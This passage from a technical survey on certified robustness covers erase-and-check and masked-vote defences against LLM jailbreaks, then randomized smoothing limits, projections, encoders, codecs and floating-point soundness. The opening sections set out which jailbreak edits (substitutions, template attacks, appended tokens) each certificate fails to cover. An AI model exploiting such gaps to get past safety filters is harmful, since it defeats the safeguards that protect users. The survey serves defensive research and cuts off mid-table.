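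If the attacker appended at most 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the method blocks the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original. For a deterministic filter, the certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, whatever the maximum number of appended tokens.

The erase-and-check argument is a valid proof for the stated attack, although *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as a heuristic. The proof does not cover substitutions, because erasing tokens cannot restore a word that the attacker replaced. It also does not guarantee that harmless prompts pass. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Real checks overlap heavily, so the actual rate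 would differ. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check lowered accuracy on benign prompts from 96.5% to 88.5% and raised the time per prompt from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds, compared with no defence.

Checking for tokens inserted in the middle of a prompt takes much more computation. For a 60-token prompt with up to three tokens inserted anywhere, there are 36,051 ways to erase three or fewer tokens.

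### Prompts with a fixed template

Cheng and colleagues' own defence masks tokens at random and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. It treats the system instructions and formatting tokens as immutable and masks only the user's text. Because language models such as Llama-3 did not learn a mask symbol in training, the defence blocks the model's attention to the masked tokens, which leaves the others in their original positions. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on partly masked prompts.

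The immutability assumption is reasonable if the application adds the template and users cannot alter it, but it means the certificate does not cover attacks on the template. The certificate also compares prompts position by position, so it covers substitutions in the user's text but not appended tokens.

The more serious problem is mathematical. Let ρ = 1 − Δ be the probability that a copy shows no changed token. The proof derives p − p_B > 2(1 − ρ), which agrees with Levine and Feizi, but the theorem and the algorithm use p − p_B > 1 − 2ρ. With two classes, the second condition reduces to p > Δ, which guarantees that the winning class keeps some of its votes but not that it keeps a majority.

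The table compares the reported radii for Llama-3-8B with the largest radii that the correct condition permits, even when the vote is unanimous. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Share of user tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the correct condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
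| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens visible and report a certified accuracy of 73.5% at five changed tokens. At this setting, a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, so no majority certificate is possible. Even the weaker condition allows a radius of at most 7 with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, so it cannot explain the radius of 8.

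### Replacing masks with similar words

*CluCERT* tries to certify larger radii by making the copies more natural. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The method then masks some of these words, replaces them with similar ones, and groups the resulting copies by meaning. Only predictions on copies in the largest group count toward the vote.

The certificate multiplies the possible loss of votes by a factor γ between 0 and 1, representing how well the replacements preserve the meaning. In the example with 20 words and five visible, setting γ = 0.5 in the two-class condition p − γΔ > 0.5 would raise the certified radius from 2 to 6. But six changes leave at least one changed word visible in 87% of the copies. The larger radius is valid only if γ is a proven upper limit for every possible attack, not just an average over typical texts.

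Each of the other steps also needs a guarantee. The certificate counts changes in the shortened text, but changing one word of the original could make the language model select different words. If the method replaces a hidden word with one of its synonyms, the replacement depends on the word that the attacker chose, so hiding a changed word no longer removes its influence. In the grouping step, an attack might change which group is the largest. *CluCERT* proves that grouping does not reduce the computed radius if it raises the winner's vote share and lowers those of its rivals. That result applies to the votes on the received text, but a worst-case certificate must also bound how grouping affects the votes on every altered text.

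## Certificates for compressed inputs and the limits set by dimension

Compression by a language model, as in *CluCERT*, is very hard to bound in the worst case. Images can be compressed with a much simpler encoder, a linear projection, which replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums. The main reason to use one is that certificates based on random noise get weaker as images get larger, at least against attacks that change every pixel a little.

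### When every pixel moves

Gaussian smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius R. A change of up to ε in each of d values has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so the certificate also covers an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so R = 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3 levels out of 255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the same R gives an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of a level, which allows no change to a stored image because its values change by whole levels. Covering a change of one level in every value would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

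The ℓp distance adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root, so a larger p gives more weight to the largest change. For p ≥ 2, the ℓp radius is the ℓ2 radius R divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10 the divisor is 1 for p = 2, 7.4 for p = 4 and 55.4 for p = ∞.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give guarantees for general ℓp distances. In 2020, three groups showed that using other kinds of noise offers little benefit when p is above 2.

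### A classifier that adds up the pixels

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently for each input value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. To limit the certificate, they need only one bad base classifier with the given vote shares, and they choose one that compares the sum of the input values with a threshold.

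Suppose there are two classes, and each input value is measured as its difference from the corresponding value in x, so the total at x is 0. Noise gives this total a mean of 0 and a variance of dσ². The base classifier votes for the winning class when the total is below a threshold s, chosen so that the class's vote share is p. An attacker who adds ε to every value raises the total by dε. Once dε is larger than s, more than half of the noisy totals exceed the threshold, and the smoothed classifier predicts the other class.

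Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Here it implies that S exceeds s with probability at most dσ²/(2s²). This probability is 1 − p, so s is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p))). The ℓ∞ radius cannot be larger than s/d, which gives

ℓ∞ radius ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − p))

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and d = 3,072, the limit is 7.3 levels. Gaussian noise with the same σ and vote share certifies 3.8 levels, so no other noise of this type could double the radius. An attacker can shift the total in proportion to d, while the total's random spread grows only with √d.

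The limit becomes loose when p is close to 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, and this limit stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate. Uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise at large d because its ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With σ = 0.5, the radius for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 is below 0.15 levels even if the vote is unanimous.

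### Dropping the assumptions about the noise

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows the noise to be dependent across pixels and to vary in distribution between them. It only requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the winning class leads by more than some gap. The noise distribution must then stay nearly the same under any shift the attacker can make. An attacker who can change each of d pixel values by up to ε can move the input an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so certifying robustness to this attacker is almost as hard as certifying that ℓ2 distance. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives close to the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

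For ℓ∞, the variance of the noise on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to d, while the range of pixel values stays fixed. If the method must certify changes of 8 levels whenever the winning class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the theorem's constants imply a minimum for the typical noise per value. On CIFAR-10 this minimum is 0.09 of the pixel range, which is harmless, but on ImageNet it is 0.61, which would hide most of the picture.

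Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, go further and let the noise differ from one input to the next. They add the mild accuracy condition that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier must have noticeably different vote shares at the two inputs. Robustness requires noisy copies of nearby inputs to be hard to tell apart, while accuracy requires noisy copies of distant inputs to be distinguishable. In high dimensions, these two conditions limit the ℓ∞ radius to the order of 1/√d. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii need not shrink as d increases, but they cannot grow with it.

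All three results concern certificates that use only vote shares, so they do not limit the true robustness of any particular network. Yang and colleagues point out that measuring more about the base classifier could avoid the limit, although one algorithm that does so takes about 100 times as long. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, describe another approach, double sampling, which also measures the vote share under a second kind of noise. It can reach ℓ2 radii of order √d, enough to cancel the loss for ℓ∞, but it adds computation. In their survey, they found many studies of the dimension problem but few attempts to solve it.

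### Random bit strings

Discrete inputs can limit the robustness of the classifier itself as well as what can be proved about it. Suppose all strings of 784 bits, the size of a black-and-white digit image, are equally likely, and the class depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The number of ones averages 392 with a standard deviation of √784/2 = 14, so about 98% of strings are within 33 ones of the boundary. An attacker can change the class of any of these strings by flipping at most about 33 bits, or 4% of the total.

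A theorem Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 implies that no other even split of the strings does better. The number of flips grows with √d, so it shrinks as a share of the input. For a million bits, the number is about 1,200, or 0.12%.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves limits on robustness for every classification task on uniformly random bit strings. It counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong about the altered string, so a changed prediction does not count if the correct class changed to match. Even under this definition, if a classifier mislabels 1% of the 784-bit strings, then by Harper's theorem at least half of all strings are within about 33 bit flips of a mislabelled one.

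These limits may not apply to real data, which do not resemble random strings. If one class consists of nearly black images and the other of nearly white ones, the same majority rule tolerates almost 392 flips. According to *Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved a general version of this for continuous inputs. A robust classifier can exist for balanced classes only if each class is concentrated in a very small part of the input space. If those parts are also far enough apart, assigning each input to the nearest one gives a robust classifier. These conditions are difficult to check for real datasets.

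Photographs seem to be concentrated in this sense. Most of the variation among CIFAR-10 images lies in a few hundred directions out of 3,072, so a projection can discard the others and lose little detail.

### A ball becomes a cylinder

Suppose the encoder projects an input of n values onto r directions by computing e(x) = Uᵀx, where U is an n × r matrix with orthonormal columns. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to these r numbers and takes the usual vote. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, call this method projected randomized smoothing.

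Suppose the vote gives a certified radius R around Uᵀx. An attacker who adds δ to the raw input moves the representation by Uᵀδ. By the general encoder rule, the prediction stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 length. For example, suppose the input has two values and U is the single column (0.6, 0.8), with R = 0.5. The change (0.8, −0.6) moves the representation by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the certificate covers it and any multiple of it. The change (1, −0.25) moves the representation by 0.4 and is also covered, although its length is 1.03. But (0.3, 0.4), whose length is only 0.5, already uses up the whole radius.

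The certified region is a cylinder in the raw input space. Its cross-section is a ball of radius R in the r directions that the projection keeps, and it extends without limit in the n − r directions that the projection discards. An attacker who can choose any direction can leave the region by moving just beyond R along a kept direction, so the certified ℓ2 radius in the raw input is still R.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, prove that adding the noise before or after the projection gives the same votes, because projected Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, with the same σ in each kept direction. Projected smoothing is therefore ordinary smoothing with a base classifier that starts by projecting. The projection adds to the proof the fact that this classifier ignores the discarded directions.

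### More noise in fewer directions

A projection can still increase R itself. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√n in n dimensions and about σ√r after projection to r dimensions. If the image keeps most of its length, σ can grow by a factor of √(n/r) before the ratio of noise to image reaches its value without the projection. For the same vote share, R grows by the same factor.

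Awasthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. They kept 200 of 1,024 directions for each colour channel, so √(n/r) is 2.26. They compared their method with the best earlier one, which trains the smoothed classifier on attacked images. Among networks with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0, theirs classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly, and the earlier method about 50%. The earlier method was better at very small radii, because the projection removes some useful detail.

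The formula allows σ to grow by a factor of 2.26, but Awasthi and colleagues multiplied that factor by an adjustable number and got the best results with 0.5, which raises σ by only 13%. So much of the improvement presumably has another cause, such as the network no longer having to learn which directions contain mostly noise.

### The ℓ∞ radius after a projection

The largest ℓ2 movement that an ℓ∞ attacker can cause may also be smaller after a projection. Let Π = UUᵀ be the matrix that projects an input and rebuilds it in its original form. If no value changes by more than ε, the representation moves by at most ε‖Π‖∞→2, where ‖Π‖∞→2 is the greatest length of Πv among all v with entries between −1 and 1. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore at least

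R/‖Π‖∞→2

Without a projection, this norm is √n, which gives the loss described above. With a projection to r dimensions, the norm lies between √r and √n. For n = 3,072, r = 200 and R = 0.5, the ℓ∞ radius is 2.3 levels without the projection and at most 9.0 levels with it.

Getting close to the best case requires each kept direction to depend mainly on a few input values. In two dimensions, projecting onto (1, 0) gives a norm of 1, while projecting onto (0.707, 0.707) gives √2 (about 1.414), which is no better than keeping both dimensions. This is a serious problem for photographs, because overall brightness is one of the main ways they differ. If the projection keeps the direction that brightens all values equally, an attacker can use it, so the norm is √n and the radius returns to 2.3 levels.

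Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by measuring changes in the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness to fine detail, with one coefficient for each. It is a rotation, so it preserves ℓ2 distances, but it represents overall brightness with just one coefficient per colour channel. Awasthi and colleagues then use a version of PCA biased toward directions with few large entries.

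The resulting projection kept 200 directions per channel, or 600 in all. Its norm was at most 30.2, compared with 55.4 without projection and a theoretical minimum of 24.5. For R = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.0165 per coefficient, or 4.2/255, compared with 2.3/255 without projection. Certified accuracy against changes to the coefficients was considerably higher than with the earlier method on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

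These radii limit changes to the coefficients, not to the pixels. Brightening every pixel by one level changes each channel's brightness coefficient by 32/255, nearly eight times the allowed 4.2/255. The original ℓ2 certificate covers this change, because the change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.22. Awasthi and colleagues argue that limits on the coefficients are useful in their own right, because a large change to a single coefficient produces a visible pattern even when every pixel changes only slightly.

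### A safe upper bound on the norm

The value used for the norm has to be an upper bound, because dividing R by a lower bound could overstate the radius. Searching for a v that makes Πv long would give only a lower bound. Finding the exact norm is NP-hard, so Awasthi and colleagues compute an upper bound that remains valid at every step of the calculation.

The idea is to give each entry a positive weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to n. Let λ be the smallest number for which

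‖Πv‖² ≤ λ(α₁v₁² + ... + αₙvₙ²)

holds for every v. Computing λ is a standard eigenvalue problem. Since no vᵢ² is larger than 1, the sum in brackets is at most n, so the norm is at most √(λn). This holds for any choice of weights, and the algorithm keeps adjusting them to lower the bound.

For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the exact norm is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Equal weights give λ = 1 and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.414, while weights of 0.857 and 1.143 give λ = 0.98 and a bound of √1.96 = 1.4, which matches the exact norm. In general, the bound from the best weights exceeds the true norm by at most about 25%.

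### Measuring a certificate by its volume

A cylinder covers many changes that a ball of the same radius does not, but its certified radius does not measure this extra coverage. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare certificates by volume. The cylinder is infinitely long, so they count only the part inside the unit cube of valid images.

The method cannot compute this part exactly, so it derives a lower bound from Vaaler's 1979 theorem, which implies that any flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1 in its own dimension. In a unit square, for example, every line through the centre is at least 1 long inside the square. The cylinder consists of many such slices side by side. Slices that miss the centre can be smaller, so the method first calculates how close the slice through x comes to the centre. This took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed too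 much memory for ImageNet.

The projection kept 450 principal components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The comparison includes ANCER, a method that fits the shape of the noise to each image. Pfrommer and colleagues left out the correction that makes ANCER's certificates valid, and this omission favours ANCER.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Median certified volume | SVHN accuracy | Median certified volume |
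|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| Ordinary Gaussian smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| ANCER | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |

In 3,072 dimensions, a small change in a ball's radius greatly changes its volume. Increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 2 × 10¹³. The improvement in volume over ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, a factor of 10¹²⁰², is equivalent to multiplying the radius by about 2.5.

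The volume of a certified region can grow while the certified distance in its worst direction stays the same. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radii in the projected space are similar to those of ordinary smoothing, and they attribute the gain in volume to the discarded directions. The two certificates are about equally strong against an attacker who can choose any direction.

Pfrommer and colleagues' attack experiments support this objection, although they also show that the discarded directions matter. They attacked an ordinary network using only directions in which the images hardly vary. The network was vulnerable to these attacks, and a projection that discards those directions provably removes this weakness. But the attacks needed a limit on each pixel roughly four times as high to succeed about as often as unrestricted ones.

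The cylinder argument also requires the projection to be the same for every input. Pfrommer and colleagues mention an earlier defence, later broken by other researchers, that kept only the largest DCT coefficients of each image. An attacker can influence which coefficients are largest, so the argument would not have applied to that defence.

### Splitting an image in two

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dimension without discarding any pixels. The method divides the image into blocks of two by two pixels, then forms one sub-image from one diagonal of each block and a second from the other diagonal. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so each sub-image still shows most of the picture. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each sub-image. For each class, the method adds the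 share of copies assigned to it by each network, and it predicts the class with the largest sum.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the winning class's vote shares on the two halves. The class is certain to win as long as the shares add up to more than 1. If the attacker moves the halves by ℓ2 distances of d₁ and d₂, the Gaussian bound guarantees this when

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d₁/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − d₂/σ) > 1

By the symmetry of the normal distribution, this is the same as d₁ + d₂ < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves share no pixels, so the whole change has length √(d₁² + d₂²), and d₁ + d₂ is at most √2 times this length. The certified radius is therefore

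R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.5 and both vote shares at 0.95, R is 1.16, compared with 0.82 for the same share on the whole image. R is larger by this factor of √2 only if each half gets as high a vote share as the whole image would. If one share falls to 0.75, R drops to 0.82, the same as for the whole image.

Xia and colleagues present the splitting method as a remedy for an ℓ2 radius that shrinks like 1/√d. That rate applies when the total length of the noise stays fixed as the image grows. If σ per pixel is fixed instead, the length of the noise grows with √d, which cancels the 1/√d factor, so the limit they cite does not shrink. The benefit of splitting is therefore a constant factor at any image size.

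The table gives their results for networks that they trained on noisy images. Each figure is the better of two noise levels.

| Images and method | σ | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole image | 0.25 or 0.50 | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two halves | 0.18 or 0.36 | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two halves | 0.25 or 0.50 | 78.1% | 48.7% | 24.5% | 12.9% |
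| ImageNet, whole image | 0.25 or 0.50 | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, two halves | 0.18 or 0.36 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet, two halves | 0.25 or 0.50 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 29.8% |

Reducing σ by a factor of about √2 keeps the radius for a given vote share the same and makes the images easier to recognise, which explains the higher accuracy at small radii. The largest gains came when a separate model first removed noise from the images. With this denoising, splitting raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet.

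### Learned encoders

A neural network can compress an image further than a projection can, but its certificate needs a proven stretch factor L. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) builds the encoder from orthogonal layers, which never increase distances. This guarantees L = 1, so the radius certified for the compressed image also holds for the original.

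The main benefit is speed, because the encoder runs once per image and only the smaller remaining part of the network processes the noisy copies. Zeng, Su and Huang report certified accuracy competitive with ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with much less computation. Pfrommer and colleagues consider the certificate highly conservative, because the ball in the raw input excludes all the larger changes that the encoder would suppress.

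Most existing encoders are not orthogonal. *Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* starts with an image encoder already trained to resist attacks. The method trains the encoder further so that the encoded images of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, then assigns each image to the best-fitting class. It needs no random copies because the class scores are simple quadratic functions.

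Let m be the margin, the lead of the best class over the second best. If the encoded image moves by a distance t, the lead falls by at most 2ct + qt², where c depends on the slopes of the scores and q on their curvature. Setting this equal to m and solving for t gives

t = m/(c + √(c² + qm))

With m = 5, c = 2 and q = 1, t = 5/(2 + 3) = 1. Dividing t by the encoder's stretch factor L gives the radius for the original image, so L = 4 would give a radius of 0.25.

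The experiments, however, only estimate L from 1,000 random samples near each image, with the CLEVER method. The reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 78.2%, compared with 60.2% for the best listed competitor, but it rests on this estimate, while the competitors' figures come from proofs. Multiplying limits for the individual layers, as LipsLev does, would give a proven L, but it could be very large for a deep encoder.

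Some studies measure robustness only within the encoded space. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) examines concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then use them to choose a class. On bird photographs, these models generally had smaller certified radii than standard networks when Gaussian noise altered the hidden code from which a generator makes an image. When the noise instead flipped concepts at random, more noise could increase the certified number of flips while lowering accuracy. These radii measure changes to the code or the concepts, not to pixels.

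*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the random sampling with calculations on class probabilities, of which there are far fewer than pixels. This reduces the computation needed to certify an image by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to 494 times on small devices. Although these calculations are low-dimensional, the classifier still receives the full image rather than a compressed input.

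### JPEG and other codecs

JPEG, the most widely used image encoder, converts the colours, cuts each colour channel into blocks of eight by eight pixels and computes 64 DCT coefficients per block. It then divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result. The table has larger numbers for the coefficients that represent fine detail, which people hardly notice, so many of those coefficients become zero.

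Every step before the rounding is linear, so the cylinder argument would apply to those steps. The argument fails for rounding because rounding has no finite stretch factor. If the table entry is 16, a coefficient of 23.9 becomes 16 and one of 24.1 becomes 32, so a change of 0.2 turns into a change of 16. An even smaller change across 24 could do the same.

The certificate based on rounding cells is still valid. For a greyscale image, an ℓ2 change of length t moves each coefficient by at most t, so the certified radius is the distance from the nearest coefficient to an edge of its cell. But if 100 coefficients are spread evenly over cells of width 16, the nearest one is typically only about 0.08 from an edge. Changing a single pixel by one level is a change of length 1, so a certificate with that radius covers no other stored image.

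Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels before compression gives the usual certificate, but the proof does not benefit from the compression. Randomly shifting the edges of the quantization cells, as Levine and Feizi do for pixels, is more promising. Their argument would also work for DCT coefficients, with the ℓ1 distance measured between coefficients instead of pixels.

Researchers have mostly used codecs as defences without proving robustness guarantees. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) chooses the rounding steps to remove as much of an attack as possible and combines them with training on noisy images. *FenceBox* (2020) includes versions of JPEG and WebP, a newer image format, that randomise the rounding strength for each image. The smooth-approximation attack that weakened thermometer encoding can also target these defences.

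No published certificate appears to benefit from JPEG's rounding. The closest related result concerns gamma correction, which brightens or darkens an image by raising each pixel value to a power. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) certifies classifiers against this change, including the errors from rounding the altered values to the available colour levels. The attacker controls only the strength of the correction, a single number, so the rounding errors are much easier to bound than for arbitrary changes to an image.

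Learned codecs replace the DCT with a neural network and round its output. A certificate for such a codec would need a proven stretch factor for the network and a way to handle the rounding. None of the methods for learned encoders described above provides both.

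## Computing a certificate without sampling or rounding errors

Every smoothing formula so far assumes that the vote share p is known and that arithmetic is exact. A real program estimates p from a limited number of random copies and rounds most of the numbers it computes. Either error can make the radius too large, and then the certificate is false even though the theorem behind it is correct.

### From votes to a radius

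Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, set out the usual procedure, which comes from Cohen and colleagues:

1. Classify a small sample of random copies and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Draw a new, larger sample and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on the class's true vote share, using a method that errs with probability at most 0.001.
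4. If the bound is above one half, look up the radius for it. Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample has to be new because the class that wins a sample has often won partly by chance. Suppose two classes each have exactly half the votes. Each has up to a 0.1% chance of getting a lower bound above one half, so a program that used the same copies for both steps could be wrong 0.2% of the time. With a new second sample, if the first sample picks the wrong class, the program will almost always abstain rather than issue a false certificate. Yang and colleagues used 64 copies for the first step and 100,000 for the second.

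Step 3 normally uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n copies vote for the class, the bound is the true vote share p at which the probability of k or more votes is 0.001. When all n copies agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the bound is 0.001^(1/n). The table shows what a unanimous vote can certify.

| Copies, all with the same vote | Lower bound on the vote share | Certified bit flips, flip rate 0.2 | Certified ℓ2 radius, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 |
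|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 6 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 9 | 1.91 |

A few dissenting votes greatly reduce the number of flipped bits that a small sample can certify. A true vote share of 99.5% would certify four. With 995 votes out of 1,000, the lower bound on the share is about 0.984, which certifies only two. With 99,500 out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.994, which is enough for four.

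The bound also requires the votes to be independent. Voráček and Hein give the example of a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterwards. The procedure would certify the first class, so a base classifier's output must not depend on earlier calls.

### Errors over a whole test set

The error probability of 0.1% applies to each input separately. On 10,000 test images, up to ten lower bounds will be too high on average, and at least one error is almost certain if the errors are independent and each has the full 0.1% probability. Certified accuracy can therefore be too high by 0.1 percentage points on average, but not more. (A bound that is slightly too high does not always produce a false certificate, because the true vote share may still be enough for the radius.)

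To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 certificates hold at once, one can divide the 0.1% error probability by the number of images, which allows each image an error probability of one in ten million. For 100,000 unanimous votes, this reduces the Gaussian radius in the table from 1.91 to 1.80 and the number of certified bit flips from nine to seven.

This correction does not require the errors to be independent, which is useful because Voráček and Hein save time by using the same random noise for every image. Each certificate still has an error probability of 0.1%, but many could fail together.

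### How rounding can produce a false certificate

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the usual choice for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits. When a program adds a small number to a large one, it loses the last digits of the small number.

Voráček and Hein used this loss to build a base classifier that can tell which input a noisy copy came from. For a chosen pixel value a, it returns class 1 if

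(x − a) + a = x

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. But suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a is 0.824. Noise of 0.0313 turns a into 0.8553, which the computer rounds to 0.855. Subtracting a gives 0.031, and adding it back gives 0.855, so the copy passes the test. If the original pixel is 0, the same noise gives x = 0.0313. Subtracting a now gives −0.7927, which rounds to −0.793. Adding a back gives 0.031 instead of 0.0313, so this copy fails.

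In the experiment, a was 210/255, or about 0.82, and σ was 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a passed the test, but only 46% of the copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore gives different answers at two points 0.82 apart, yet the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a. The radius would have been 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson confidence bound, but Voráček and Hein used a simpler and weaker one.

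The Gaussian proof depends on the overlap between the noise distributions around two inputs. Rounding removes part of this overlap, because some floating-point numbers can come from one input but not the other. The effect on a single pixel may be only 1%, but it compounds over the many pixels in an image. Voráček and Hein calculate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image there is another image, at most two levels away in each value, for which the probability that it could also have produced a noisy copy of the first is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

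They also tested a base classifier that checks the equation for every value in an image. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they raised 512 randomly chosen values by one level, an ℓ2 change of less than 0.09. At most 20% of the noisy copies of the altered images passed, although the procedure certifies a radius of 3.81 around the originals.

A related classifier, which sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes, had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images. But each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier works by storing the test images, so a dishonest company could use it to pass a certification test if it knew the images in advance.

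### Noise in whole levels

For the deep networks that Voráček and Hein considered, the bound on the stretch factor was between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. Bounds this large cannot certify the base classifier at every noisy copy, even against an attack as small as the rounding error.

Their repair avoids adding real-valued noise. The repaired base classifier first rounds each noisy value to a whole level, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues still applies. After rounding, and apart from a limit on extreme values, a noisy pixel is the original level plus a whole number, which the program can draw directly.

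The probability of each whole number is the area under the Gaussian curve over an interval one level wide. The program calculates these areas once, in high-precision arithmetic, and stores them in a table that assigns a whole number to each random 64-bit integer. With σ = 0.5 (127.5 levels), a pixel has about a 0.31% chance of keeping its level, so about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible integers mean "no change". A few integers fall on the border between two entries, and the program can count any copy that uses one as a vote against the class.

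The repair relies on quantized inputs because one table then works for every pixel. Real-valued inputs would need a separate table for each value, but the program can instead round the input first and reduce the certified radius by the distance the input moved. With steps of 0.001, this distance is at most 0.028 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the deployed system also rounds the attacked input, the program has to subtract a second rounding distance.

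For the single-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the other class. Results for ordinary networks barely changed. On one CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy under the two procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any noise level. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all images shared the same noise, and to 31.7 seconds when each image had new noise.

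The random integers must also be reliable. Most programs calculate them from a starting value, and a base classifier could in principle detect the pattern. Voráček and Hein suggest using cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness.

Another way to avoid floating-point errors is to use only integers. Haowen Lin and colleagues proposed an integer-only smoothing method for small devices in 2021. Voráček and Hein could not confirm its proof, which assumes that a certain set of noise values has a probability exactly equal to the estimated vote share. Integer noise allows only some probabilities, so in general no such set exists.

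### Rounding errors in other certifiers

Methods that use no random noise can also round a radius up. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples at the edge of the certified region. Their attack moves the input towards the decision boundary by the certified radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

They counted successes in two ways. Under the weaker standard, the computed length of the change must be no larger than the certified radius. This length can contain a rounding error, so a success doesn't prove that the radius is wrong. Under the stricter standard, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length must be no larger than the radius.

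| Certified model and method | Success, weaker standard | Success, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact distance formula | about 50% | about 5% |
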